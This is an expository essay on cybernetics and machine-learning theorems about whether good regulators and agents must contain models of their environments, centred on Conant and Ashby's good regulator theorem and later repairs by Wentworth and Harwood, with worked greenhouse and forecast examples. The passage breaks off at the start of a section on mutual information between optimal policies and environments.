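# Theorems that competent agents and regulators must model their environments

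## What a theorem about necessary models has to state

Several theorems in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), control theory and machine learning set out conditions under which a system that controls its surroundings well, or achieves goals in them, must have a model of those surroundings. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved the best known of these, the good regulator theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They wrote that it moved model-making "from optional to compulsory". If regulation requires a model, they argued, an engineer designing traffic control for an airport can begin with one without worrying that the work will turn out useless, and neurophysiologists can search the brain for models knowing that they must be there.

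Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, seemed to take the opposite view when he wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that "the world is its own best model." Early mobile robots such as Shakey, which SRI built in the late 1960s, sensed a room, built a model of it, planned a path inside the model and only then moved, extremely slowly. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors instead. He held that complete internal models of the world are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action, though he allowed partial models for particular tasks. He also thought his approach could extend to human intelligence. Researchers now cite theorems against him. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) present their proof as a formal answer to the question Brooks's position raises.

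The two sides may not be disagreeing about the same thing, and finding out requires some vocabulary.

### Basic terms

A regulator, or controller, is a system whose actions keep some outcome within a desired range despite disturbances. A driver keeping a car in its lane in a crosswind is a regulator. The environment is everything outside the regulator that affects the outcome. For the driver, that means the car, the road and the wind. Control theorists divide the environment into the plant, which here is the car, and the source of disturbances, which here is the wind.

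A state is a description of a system at one moment, complete enough that knowing its past would not improve a forecast. In noughts and crosses, the state is the marks on the grid. Regulators also have states, though some have very few.

Machine learning researchers usually say "agent" where control theorists say "controller". An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its action. A taxi driver who turns left at a corner for the station and right for the airport is following a policy that takes the goal as an input.

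Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. If a commuter catches the early train on 72 mornings in 100, and could catch it on 80 with the best possible habit, the regret is 8 percentage points as a difference, or one tenth as a fraction of the best. Different theorems use different measures.

A homomorphism is a map that preserves structure but may merge distinct things. Converting a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour clock merges 3:00 with 15:00, but adding five hours and then converting still gives the same answer as converting and then adding five hours. In symbols, *h*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*′(*h*(*s*)), where *f* advances the original, *f*′ advances the copy and *h* translates from the original to the copy. If *h* merges nothing and covers the whole copy, it is an isomorphism.

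### Necessity against sufficiency

A model can suffice for good control, and showing this doesn't take a deep theorem. A planner with an accurate model, a goal and enough computing time can work out which actions lead to the goal. But this doesn't show that a model is necessary, because there may be other ways to succeed.

To prove that good control requires a model, a theorist has to rule out good control without one. The claim is that every regulator in some class that performs to the stated standard has a model. One regulator in the class that meets the standard without a model would refute this claim, but not the sufficiency claim. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) mentions simple simulated creatures from the field of Artificial Life that do their tasks with no apparent model. If the theorem is true, either its class excludes such creatures,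 or they fall short of its standard, or they have a model in the theorem's sense of the word.

A theorem that competent agents must have a model also does not show that having a model makes an agent competent. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have an excellent model and perform badly because it plans badly. Nor does the theorem show that a competent agent uses its model to plan.

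### Five things that "has a model" can mean

Conant and Ashby found no natural limit to what counts as a model. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model. A relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map on which only the connections are right are also models, though a little less plainly. They conceded that one could assert practically anything about models and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". Later theorems and their critics' responses contain at least four more definitions.

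Conant and Ashby chose the *mapping* sense of "model", in which a regulator is a model of a system if its actions are a function of the system's states, so that the same state always brings the same action. Nothing inside the regulator has to resemble anything outside it, so a lookup table would qualify.

Control theorists require more of a model. Under their internal model principle, the controller contains a part whose motion reproduces the disturbances it must cancel. For example, a stabiliser that counters a regular swell would contain an oscillator with the same period as the swell. The controller models the exosystem, which is whatever generates the disturbances and the signals that the controller must follow. We can call this the *reproduced-dynamics* sense of modelling.

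In the account by Virgo and colleagues, an observer assigns to each state *x* of the regulator a set ψ(*x*) of environment states. When the regulator is in *x*, the observer interprets it as "believing" that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(*x*). The assignment has to be consistent: after each action and sensor input, the set assigned to the regulator's new state must include every environment state that a person reasoning from the old set would still consider possible. It may include others, which makes the belief vaguer than necessary. The beliefs depend on the observer as well as the regulator, so another observer may attribute different ones. This *attributed-belief* sense differs so much from reproduced dynamics that *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), which establishes a link between the two, calls the link "somewhat surprising".

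Richens and colleagues use "world model" in an *extractable* sense, meaning a model that an outsider can compute from the agent's policy. The model is an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given each state and action. Any estimate within a stated error of the true values counts. Because it covers the consequences of actions, one could use it to simulate the environment, whether or not the agent itself does so.

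In the sense closest to ordinary talk about minds, a system has a model of its environment if some internal state stands for the environment and the system uses that state to choose what to do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define this precisely for neural networks, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films the living room, and the network turns the image into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. The model is causal if that position accounts for how the robot moves.

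Researchers can test whether a system uses a representation by changing it and observing the system's output. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when experimenters fixed that neuron at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. A system can have a model in this *used-representation* sense without predicting the effects of its actions, but researchers have to look inside the system to tell whether it has one. Correct predictions are not enough, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in crediting such a program with a model of the game.

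### A thermostat under each meaning

The simplest kind of thermostat has a strip of two bonded metals that bends as the room warms. In this example, the strip closes a contact below 22 °C, which turns the heater on, and opens it at 22 °C or above, which turns the heater off. Virgo and colleagues give 19 to 25 °C as the range that a good thermostat might maintain. Suppose the room starts in this range and, between consecutive readings, warms by between zero and one degree with the heater on and cools by between zero and one degree with it off.

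The thermostat is a model in the mapping sense, since the heater's setting is a function of the room's temperature. The model is very coarse because it merges all temperatures into two classes.

An observer can also attribute beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is at least 19 °C but below 22 °C while the heater runs, and that it is between 22 and 25 °C while the heater is off. Under the assumed conditions, these attributions are always correct. If a room at 21.6 °C warms to 22.4 °C, the contact opens and the attributed belief changes too.

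The thermostat does not, however, reproduce the dynamics of the disturbance that the heating has to counter. The outdoor temperature rises and falls over 24 hours, but nothing in the thermostat goes through a 24-hour cycle of its own. If the strip were sealed in a box at constant temperature, it would not move.

The thermostat also has no model in the extractable sense. It would follow the same rule and do its job in both a draughty cottage and a well-insulated flat, provided that both stay within the assumed limits, so nobody could work out from the rule alone how quickly either one loses heat. Turning the dial would not help, because that only moves the threshold.

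The thermostat only partly qualifies as having a model in the used-representation sense. The bend of its strip corresponds to the temperature and drives the switch, so pushing the strip over with a finger can turn on the heater in a warm room. But Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out uninteresting cases. One is that the model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could have computed it directly from the input. The thermostat fails this condition because the strip is the sensor, so the "internal state" is just the input.

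Two people can therefore disagree about whether a thermostat has a model of its room and both be right.

### Four questions for every theorem

Each theorem needs an answer to the same four questions:

1. Which environments does it cover?
2. What standard of performance must the system meet?
3. In which sense does the system then have a model?
4. Does a trivial model count?

The two theorems assume different kinds of environment, and neither covers all the environments the other does. Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, which the agent observes in full and in which it can get from any state to any other. Virgo and colleagues let the agent see only part of its environment, as any animal or robot does, but their environments are deterministic and change in discrete steps.

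Standards of performance vary just as much. Conant and Ashby discuss three: whether outcomes stay within a set of good ones, whether their typical deviation on some scale is small, and whether their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are, is small. They chose entropy, by which a heating system that held a bedroom at exactly 40 °C would be a complete success. Virgo and colleagues ask only that the outcome stay good indefinitely from at least one starting condition. Richens and colleagues ask that the agent's chance of success come within a fixed fraction of the best possible on every goal up to a given goal depth, the number of sub-goals it must achieve in sequence. A demanding standard can force a richer model on the system, but the theorem then applies to fewer systems.

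A trivial model meets the theorem's definition of a model but does not vary with the state of the environment. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it, yet it keeps the door open and their theorem applies to it. They allow trivial models deliberately, to account for systems that regulate well with no apparent model. They also decline to repeat Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should begin by building a model.

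Richens and colleagues object that the mapping from states to actions in Conant and Ashby's theorem could be constant, with the same action for every state, and they do not regard this as meaningful evidence of a model. For example, a heater stuck permanently on would satisfy the theorem's conclusion. If a device that simple qualifies, the theorem alone gives an engineer no reason to build anything more elaborate.

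### Dates of the main results

- 1970: Conant and Ashby publish the good regulator theorem.
- 1976: Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham publish the internal model principle of control theory.
- 2003: Eduardo Sontag proves a version of the internal model principle for systems that adapt.
- 2021: John Wentworth publishes a repair of the good regulator theorem.
- 2024: Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a theorem about agents that adapt to changed environments.
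- 2025: Richens and colleagues prove one about agents that achieve many multi-step goals, and Virgo and colleagues one about attributed beliefs.
- 2026: Machine learning theorists take up average performance and partial observation.

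## Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. Conant was then in the Department of Information Engineering at the University of Illinois, and Ashby had moved to Cardiff from the university's Biological Computers Laboratory. Ashby had already formulated the law of requisite variety, which, according to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), sets the range of responses an effective regulator needs. In their joint paper, he and Conant considered whether anything that regulates a system must also model it. The theorem is correct, and its proof takes only a few paragraphs, but it is much narrower than the paper's title.

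### The regulation problem

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with five sets, which they took from G. Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950):

- *D* contains the disturbances.
- *S* contains the events in the system that the regulator has to deal with.
- *R* contains the regulator's responses.
- *Z* contains all the possible outcomes.
- *G* contains the good outcomes and is part of *Z*.

Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the angle at which the bird flies past, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The system is the bird and the gun, and the regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain controls the shot. An outcome is good if the shot hits the bird.

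A disturbance affects both the system and the regulator. The system's state *s* and the regulator's response *r* then determine the outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*), with no randomness in this last step.

*G* is part of this set-up, but the theorem doesn't use it. The theorem's standard is minimum entropy, which Conant and Ashby preferred because it still works when people can sort outcomes into kinds but can't measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawler's catch.

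Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that react to errors from regulators that react to the causes of errors, and use a cow as an example of both. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, a thermometer in its brain shows a rise in temperature with no initial fall, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because a regulator that reacts only to errors gets its information about disturbances from those errors, so it cannot eliminate them completely. They therefore concentrate on regulators that react to causes, although they think the theorem applies to both.

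### Entropy

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are. If outcome *z* has probability *p*(*z*), then

*H*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) log₂(1/*p*(*z*)),

where the sum runs over every outcome that has some chance of occurring. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Suppose a grower finds her greenhouse too cold, fine or too hot at the end of each day. If the three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If the greenhouse is fine on two days in three and too hot on the third, the entropy is (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585), or about 0.918 bits. If it is fine every day, the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 if the greenhouse is too hot every day, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which outcomes anyone wants.

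The proof also uses the fact that moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. In a greenhouse that is only ever fine or too hot, going from probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to 5/6 and 1/6 cuts the entropy from 0.918 to 0.650 bits. If the two outcomes start out equally likely, moving probability in either direction lowers the entropy.

### The proof

Conant and Ashby start with a fixed table of outcomes ψ and a fixed probability for each state of the system. In the proof, a regulator is a set of probabilities *p*(*r*|*s*) of making each response *r* in each state *s*, so it may randomise. An optimal regulator is one that makes *H*(*Z*) as small as possible.

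1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes, *z*₁ and *z*₂.
2. Counting all states together, one of the two outcomes is at least as likely as the other. Say it is *z*₁.
3. Change the regulator so that, in this one state, it makes the response leading to *z*₁ a little more often and the other a little less often. This moves probability from *z*₂ to *z*₁, so the entropy falls.
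4. But the original regulator already had the lowest possible entropy, so the supposition was false. In each state, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever makes lead to the same outcome.
5. Randomising among these responses therefore achieves nothing. For each state, pick one of them and make it every time. The outcomes stay the same, and so does the entropy.
6. The regulator now makes exactly one response in each state. In other words, its response is a function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*).

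Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind the simplest optimal regulator. They say it is a model of the system, in the mapping sense, because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, but only to keep the proof short.

### A greenhouse with three kinds of weather

To see what the theorem selects, suppose the grower faces three equally likely kinds of weather and can either shut the vents or open them. The outcomes are as follows.

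| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vents shut** | fine | fine | too hot |
| **Vents open** | too cold | fine | fine |

If she never randomises, she has eight possible rules, since she can choose either setting for each of the three kinds of weather. Under two of them, she shuts the vents on cold days and opens them on hot days, and these two differ only on mild days. Both keep the greenhouse fine in all weather, so the entropy is 0. Four rules go wrong in one kind of weather and give 0.918 bits. The other two go wrong on both cold and hot days and give 1.585 bits.

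Now suppose she acts correctly on mild and hot days but tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to shut the vents. The greenhouse is fine with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.650 bits. If she shuts the vents on three cold days in four, the entropy falls to 0.414 bits, and if she shuts them on every cold day, it falls to 0. This is the improvement in step 3 of the proof.

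If she tosses a coin on mild days, however, both settings lead to the same outcome, so the entropy stays at 0 and she remains an optimal regulator. But her response is no longer a function of the weather, because two identical mild days can bring different settings. The theorem excludes this rule as needlessly complex and allows either of the two rules that use the same setting on every mild day.

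### Title, abstract and theorem

Conant and Ashby state their result in three ways, and each is weaker than the one before.

| Part of the paper | Which regulators | What they must be |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Every good regulator | A model of the system |
| Abstract | Any that is "maximally both successful and simple" | Isomorphic with the system |
| Theorem | The simplest optimal regulator | A function from the system's states to responses |

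The grower who tosses a coin on mild days is a counterexample to the paper's title, because she regulates perfectly but isn't a model of the weather, even in the paper's own sense. In their comments on the proof, Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, and add that these are all "unnecessarily complex".

How much the theorem shows then depends a lot on what counts as simple. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, points out that the proof establishes only that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a function of the system's state. He also doubts that a regulator without randomness is always simpler to design, since removing noise can take extra work. For example, the grower would gain nothing by paying to fix a vent motor that was erratic in mild weather. If simplicity means not randomising, then the simplest regulators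 don't randomise by definition. The proof adds that a regulator can always stop randomising without regulating any worse.

The word "isomorphic" in the abstract is also too strong, because the theorem allows *h* to merge states. In the greenhouse, *h* has to merge some because there are three kinds of weather and only two vent settings. The grower must treat mild days like either cold or hot ones.

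Even "homomorphism" would suggest more than the theorem proves. A homomorphism preserves structure, as converting a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour one preserves the addition of hours. The mapping *h* has no such structure to preserve, because the proof deals with a single round of state, response and outcome. Conant and Ashby review a definition under which one machine copies how another changes from state to state, but the definition they settle on is closest to what they call the "Black Box" case, which ignores internal states and compares only outputs.

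### Regulators that never vary

The theorem's conclusion allows trivial models, such as the heater stuck permanently on, and such a regulator can even be optimal. Thobani's example is a golf putt on ground that slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is trivially a function of the hole's location, but it would be very strange to call it a model of that location.

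Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator can count as a model of the system without doing any modelling. In the proof, the regulator responds directly to the system's state, so it could copy that state as its output, however complicated the system is.

Richens and colleagues conclude that the theorem is about determinism. On their reading, an agent that minimises entropy must, under several strong assumptions, have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. This is nearly right, but the theorem doesn't strictly require a deterministic policy, since the grower can still toss her coin on mild days.

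What the theorem counts as a model matters for the dispute with Brooks. In machine learning, a model-free method learns by trial and error which action works best in each state, without learning what the actions do to the environment. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) compares the theorem's "model" with methods that build a simplified copy of an environment. Such a copy, if built using only the best action in each state, would essentially be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it would differ little from what model-free methods already learn. The theorem therefore can't show that model-free learning is inadequate, because it counts the product of that learning as a model.

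The mapping isn't always empty, however. In the greenhouse, never touching the vents gives an outcome entropy of at least 0.918 bits, so an optimal grower must treat cold days differently from hot ones. But we learn this from the table of outcomes, because the theorem doesn't specify how many distinctions a regulator must make. In the golf example, the regulator doesn't need to make any.

### Reliably bad outcomes

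Suppose the grower gets a boiler. If she shuts the vents and runs it at full power, the greenhouse is too hot in any weather. Doing this every day gives an entropy of 0, so it counts as a complete success, like the bedroom held at exactly 40 °C.

The minimum-entropy standard can even favor a regulator that does harm. Suppose the summers become hotter, so that on hot days the greenhouse is too hot even with the vents open. A careful grower can still keep it fine on cold and mild days, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. If she instead runs the boiler on those days, the greenhouse is too hot every day and the entropy is 0. Every optimal regulator by this standard therefore overheats the plants on days when she could have kept the greenhouse fine.

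Thobani offers a more charitable reading, which he credits to a reviewer. Conant and Ashby may have thought that keeping outcomes within a narrow range was the hard part of regulation, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. This view is reasonable for a heating system with a dial, because an engineer who can hold a room at exactly 40 °C can probably hold it at 20 °C too. The view doesn't help the grower in a hot summer, because the only outcome she can guarantee is a bad one.

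Wentworth considers the entropy standard unfamiliar but not flawed, although he replaces it with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. He also finds it odd that, under the entropy standard, the best response to one piece of information can depend on what the regulator does with others. In the greenhouse, whether to run the boiler on a cold day depends on what happens on hot days, because the aim is to make all days alike. If the aim were to have as many fine days as possible, the grower could decide what to do on cold days without considering hot ones.

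### Full information about the system

Conant and Ashby introduce a regulator that gets its information from the disturbances. Their proof, though, leaves out the disturbances and assumes that the regulator chooses its response with perfect information about the system's state. Wentworth complains that they replaced one problem with another without mentioning that the two aren't equivalent.

The theorem can fail without this assumption. Suppose the grower in the earlier greenhouse, with two vent settings and no boiler, must set the vents at dawn using a forecast that is right on four days in five. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to name either of the other two kinds of weather. Her best rule is to shut the vents when the forecast is cold, open them when it is hot, and pick one setting to use whenever it is mild. The greenhouse is then fine on 90% of days, and no other use of the forecast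 gives a lower entropy. But she opens the vents on some hot days and shuts them on others, depending on the forecast. Her response is a function of the forecast, not the weather, so the best possible regulator in her position isn't a model of the system in the theorem's sense.

The result is the same if the regulator observes something other than the state, as long as it could work out the state exactly from what it observes. Wentworth thinks this is what Conant and Ashby intended. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a version for regulators that minimise entropy with imperfect knowledge, which covers cases like the unreliable forecast.

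The theorem also applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal, and in practice most are nearly optimal at best. If a grower with perfect information opened the vents on one cold day in a thousand, she would be an excellent regulator by ordinary standards, but the theorem wouldn't apply to her.

Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities of the system's states to change over time, provided they change slowly. The theorem then holds for any period in which the probabilities stay roughly constant. The best mapping may also change, so Conant and Ashby conclude that a changing system needs a "time-varying model".

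### What critics and defenders make of it

Conant and Ashby's proof is short, but readers have had trouble with the paper. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, got stuck reading it and complained on his blog in 2016 that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He also worked out his own guess at the theorem's core. Wentworth wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes criticism of the paper's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", and of a proof that does not clearly establish the main claim.

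None of these critics has shown that the theorem is false. Its most useful consequence, which Conant and Ashby mention only in passing, may be that anyone looking for the best regulator need only search the functions from states to responses. In the greenhouse, this cuts an infinite number of randomising rules down to eight functions. With *m* responses and *n* states there are *m*ⁿ functions, a number that can be huge but is always finite. An engineer with a table of outcomes could use this result without deciding what "model" means.

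Wentworth also thinks the idea of modelling has some merit. In his more modest version of the theorem, an optimal regulator with no unnecessary noise behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then chooses its response from that state alone. The theorem describes only the regulator's behaviour, so the regulator may not actually work out the state. Wentworth later added conditions, including limited memory, under which the regulator must store a model. Virgo and colleagues got closer to the original claim about every good regulator by changing the definition of "model".

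Li and colleagues, who write about machine learning, take a similar view. They find the spirit of the paper inspiring and use its idea of defining a model by isomorphism as a reference point for their own definition of a world model. But they see no immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Brains, robots and machine consciousness

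Conant and Ashby were the first to apply the theorem to brains. They compared the brain with the heart. People once assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but engineers now understand pumping well enough to measure the heart's efficiency. In the same way, they thought, neurophysiologists would be able to use a theory of regulation to work out what the brain ought to do, and they announced the foundation of a "theoretical neurology". They also said there could no longer be any question that the brain "must" model its environment.

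This doesn't follow from what they proved. A brain has only partial information about its surroundings, and nobody has shown that it minimises the entropy of anything. Even if a brain met all the conditions and never randomised needlessly, the theorem would establish only that it always responds to the same state in the same way, which a simple reflex can also do. If a cow's skin nerves always triggered the same amount of extra heat at a given air temperature, that reflex would be a model of the air temperature in Conant and Ashby's sense.

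Later writers often cited the theorem's conclusion without its qualifications. Thobani collects examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) cited the theorem as proof that the brain must "build and use" a model of its environment, meaning a representation that lets people form expectations and simulate possible futures. Piantadosi (2021) cited it to show that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Atkeson (2020), advising new robotics graduate students, cited it with the internal model principle to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

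Conant and Ashby's proof supports the claim in their title, that a good regulator *is* a model of the system, but only for a regulator whose responses are a function of the system's states. It does not show that a regulator *contains* a model, as Piantadosi describes it, or *builds and uses* one, as Seligman and colleagues say the brain does. A simulation of possible futures would be a model in the sense of a representation that is used. The proof doesn't cover such models because it doesn't involve the regulator's internal workings.

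Some theorists keep to the weaker meaning. Thobani cites Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020), who take the theorem to mean that the model is in the regulator's dynamics, including its actions over time. This is closer to what Conant and Ashby proved, but Thobani warns that this notion may be too weak to be interesting. One of the main reasons for wanting an internal model is also that an animal could use it to consider an action without performing it, which it can't do if the model consists of its actions.

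Writers on AI also use the theorem. *On Controllability of AI* presents it as proof that every effective regulator must be a model of the system. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), others use it to support machine consciousness, arguing that a system sophisticated enough to regulate its environment must contain an internal model, and that containing one is enough for some form of experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* rejects this argument because a necessary condition for regulation isn't a sufficient condition for consciousness; for example, nobody concludes that a thermostat is conscious because it regulates a room. The reply is good, but the paper also grants "entirely" that regulation requires internal models, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved.

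## Repairs to the good regulator theorem through limited memory and compression

Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the system's state and responds at once, so it needs no memory. In 2021 John Wentworth proved a version of the theorem for a regulator that must store information from its observations before it knows what the information is for. If the regulator performs as well as possible with as little memory as possible, its memory preserves everything its observations revealed about the system. Other theorists have kept the original entropy standard but relaxed the theorem's assumptions, measured how many bits of information an agent's behaviour carries about its environment, or replaced entropy with the length of a computer program.

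### Partial information

Wentworth begins by taking away the regulator's perfect view of the system. The regulator now observes *X*, which may leave the system's state *S* uncertain, and it aims for the highest expected utility. After observing *x*, its best response is the *r* that maximises

Σ *P*(*s*|*x*) *U*(*r*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the system's states and *U*(*r*, *s*) is the average utility of response *r* in state *s*. The observation affects this sum only through *P*(*s*|*x*), the probability of each state given the observation. Two observations that imply the same probabilities therefore pose the same problem. If the television and the radio both put the chance of rain at 20%, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no reason to treat the two forecasts differently.

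The response of an optimal regulator with no needless variation is therefore a function of these probabilities. This still describes only its behaviour, since the regulator could follow a table that lists a response for every observation.

### A memory that must serve several tasks

To say something about the regulator's insides, Wentworth adds a second batch of information, *Y*, and a memory, *M*. Events happen in this order:

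1. The regulator observes *X*.
2. It stores *M*, which depends only on *X*, and loses access to *X* itself.
3. It observes *Y*, which tells it what task it faces but nothing more about the system's state.
4. It responds on the basis of *M* and *Y*.

Wentworth calls the tasks "games". Each game is a different rule for how responses and states lead to outcomes. He proves, by comparing pairs of observations, that if the games are varied enough, the smallest memory that permits optimal play corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities *P*(*s*|*x*).

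If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's states, the best responses to them are the same in every task. Storing something different for each would waste memory, so the smallest memory stores the same thing for both.

If two observations imply different probabilities, then in at least one task their best responses differ. A regulator that stored the same thing for both observations would respond identically to both in that task, and at least one response would fall short of the best. To respond optimally in every task, it must therefore store different things for the two observations.

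The second half of the argument requires the possible tasks to be "varied enough", meaning that for every pair of observations that imply different probabilities, the best responses differ in at least one task. The same task can serve many pairs. It isn't enough for the observations to imply different prospects in some task, since a person may be more likely to get wet in one case than in the other and still do best to leave the umbrella at home in both.

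### Three rain forecasts

Suppose a walker hears one of three equally likely forecasts, which put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.7. She is forgetful, so she writes a symbol on her hand. An umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 0.5. If she only has to decide whether to carry one, she can use one symbol for the first two forecasts and another for the third, which takes 0.918 bits on average. She could even write "take" or "leave", which would record a decision rather than information about the weather as such.

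Suppose a friend may offer her a bet instead. The bet costs 22p and pays £1 if it rains, so it breaks even when the chance of rain is 0.22. She learns which decision she faces only after she has written her symbol.

| Chance of rain | If the task is the umbrella | If the task is the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | leave it | decline |
| **0.25** | leave it | accept |
| **0.7** | take it | accept |

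No two rows are the same, so she needs three symbols, or 1.585 bits. With the bet alone, she could merge 0.25 with 0.7. To separate 50 forecasts with bets like this one, the friend would need 49 break-even points, one in each gap between neighbouring forecasts. A task with more possible responses can replace many bets. If the friend asked her to name the chance of rain and fined her the squared difference between her number and the result (1 for rain, 0 for none), every forecast would have its own best answer.

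The bottleneck matters because it rules out the ways the walker could manage without a model. If she could hear the forecast again when her friend turned up, she could look up the right choice in a table with six entries and write nothing on her hand. If she knew the task in advance, she could store just the choice. She has to store the forecast's content because she must decide what to keep before she knows how she will use it.

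### How much the memory theorem proves

Wentworth's *M* is close to a model in the used-representation sense, since it is an internal state that stands for the system and that the regulator uses to choose its response. His result also rules out trivial models, because a memory that never varies can be optimal only if every observation implies the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes, though, that the regulator already passes all its early information through a memory, and establishes what that memory must distinguish. The memory can use any format. Someone who read the second of the walker's three symbols off her hand wouldn't know that it stood for a 0.25 chance of rain. Watching her wouldn't tell them either, because leaving the umbrella and accepting the bet shows only that she acts as if the chance were between 0.22 and 0.5. The memory records which state the system is probably in,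 but needn't contain anything about the effects of actions. The theorem doesn't specify where the regulator keeps its knowledge of those effects.

The proof requires the memory to be as small as possible only to rule out extra information, such as the name of the forecaster. Even without this requirement, any optimal regulator facing sufficiently varied tasks must store enough to recover the probabilities.

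The theorem's strongest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. Suppose the walker goes back to two symbols, merging 0.2 with 0.25, and accepts the bet whichever symbol is on her hand. She still gets the umbrella right every time, but loses an average of 2p on the bet when the forecast was 0.2. If she can tolerate that loss, she doesn't need the third symbol. The theorem doesn't cover her, but later results on imperfect agents are meant to address such cases.

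Wentworth expects his set-up to fit most neural networks in practical use, if someone matches the parts carefully. The training data would be *X*, the trained weights *M*, and each new input *Y*. This match is natural but inexact, because trained networks aren't exactly optimal and often memorise individual training examples, which a minimal memory would discard. The safer conclusion, which the walker illustrates, is that training a network on many tasks that call for different responses pushes it to keep distinctions it could lose if trained on only one.

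### Entropy with random outcomes

Wentworth didn't know whether his first step, from perfect to partial information, would work with Conant and Ashby's entropy standard. Under that standard, the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. Alfred Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the step does work. He also let the outcome be random even when the state and the response are fixed, which the 1970 theorem excluded.

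His proof relies on the concavity of entropy, which means that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, and strictly greater if the distributions differ. Suppose that a regulator, on observing *x*, sometimes makes response *r*₁ and sometimes *r*₂. Its overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the one it would get by always making *r*₁ on observing *x* and the one it would get by always making *r*₂. If these differ, at least one has lower entropy than the mixture, so the regulator would do better to stop randomising.

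For example, suppose a grower counts each day only as good or bad. If she always shuts the vents on a mild forecast, 90% of all her days are good and the entropy is 0.469 bits. If she always opens them on a mild forecast, 70% are good and the entropy is 0.881 bits. If she tosses a coin to decide, 80% are good and the entropy is 0.722 bits, which is worse than the average of the other two (0.675) and much worse than always shutting the vents.

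The same reasoning applies when two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's state. Responding differently to them is equivalent to randomising, so it either raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged. The response of an optimal regulator without needless complexity is therefore a function of these probabilities, as in Wentworth's version.

Harwood adds that this result is also about behaviour, and that in some settings a regulator that always responds the same way would satisfy it.

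A commenter on Harwood's post objected that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary control systems. A room thermostat holds the temperature at the user's chosen value without modelling or learning anything. The theorem, by contrast, doesn't involve time, its regulator never sees the outcome, and low entropy doesn't depend on where the outcomes lie. Harwood answered that the theorem is a toy model and that he couldn't think of a practical example that would meet all of these objections. He suggested that one could picture the same round repeating, as long as the system has no memory of earlier outcomes.

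A heated room does have such a memory, because its temperature at the end of one minute is its temperature at the start of the next. So the commenter is right about feedback control, and the point also counts against Wentworth's version, in which the regulator acts only once. Harwood's defence is that he wanted to know what optimisation requires, not to build better thermostats. Narrowing the range of outcomes is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. For example, a room equally likely to be at any temperature from −25 to 75 °C averages a comfortable 25 °C, but it would usually be too hot or too cold to live in.

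### How many bits an optimal policy carries

The theory comes closer to real control when the agent acts over many steps and each action changes the next state. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an outsider learns about such an agent's environment from knowing which policy is optimal in it.

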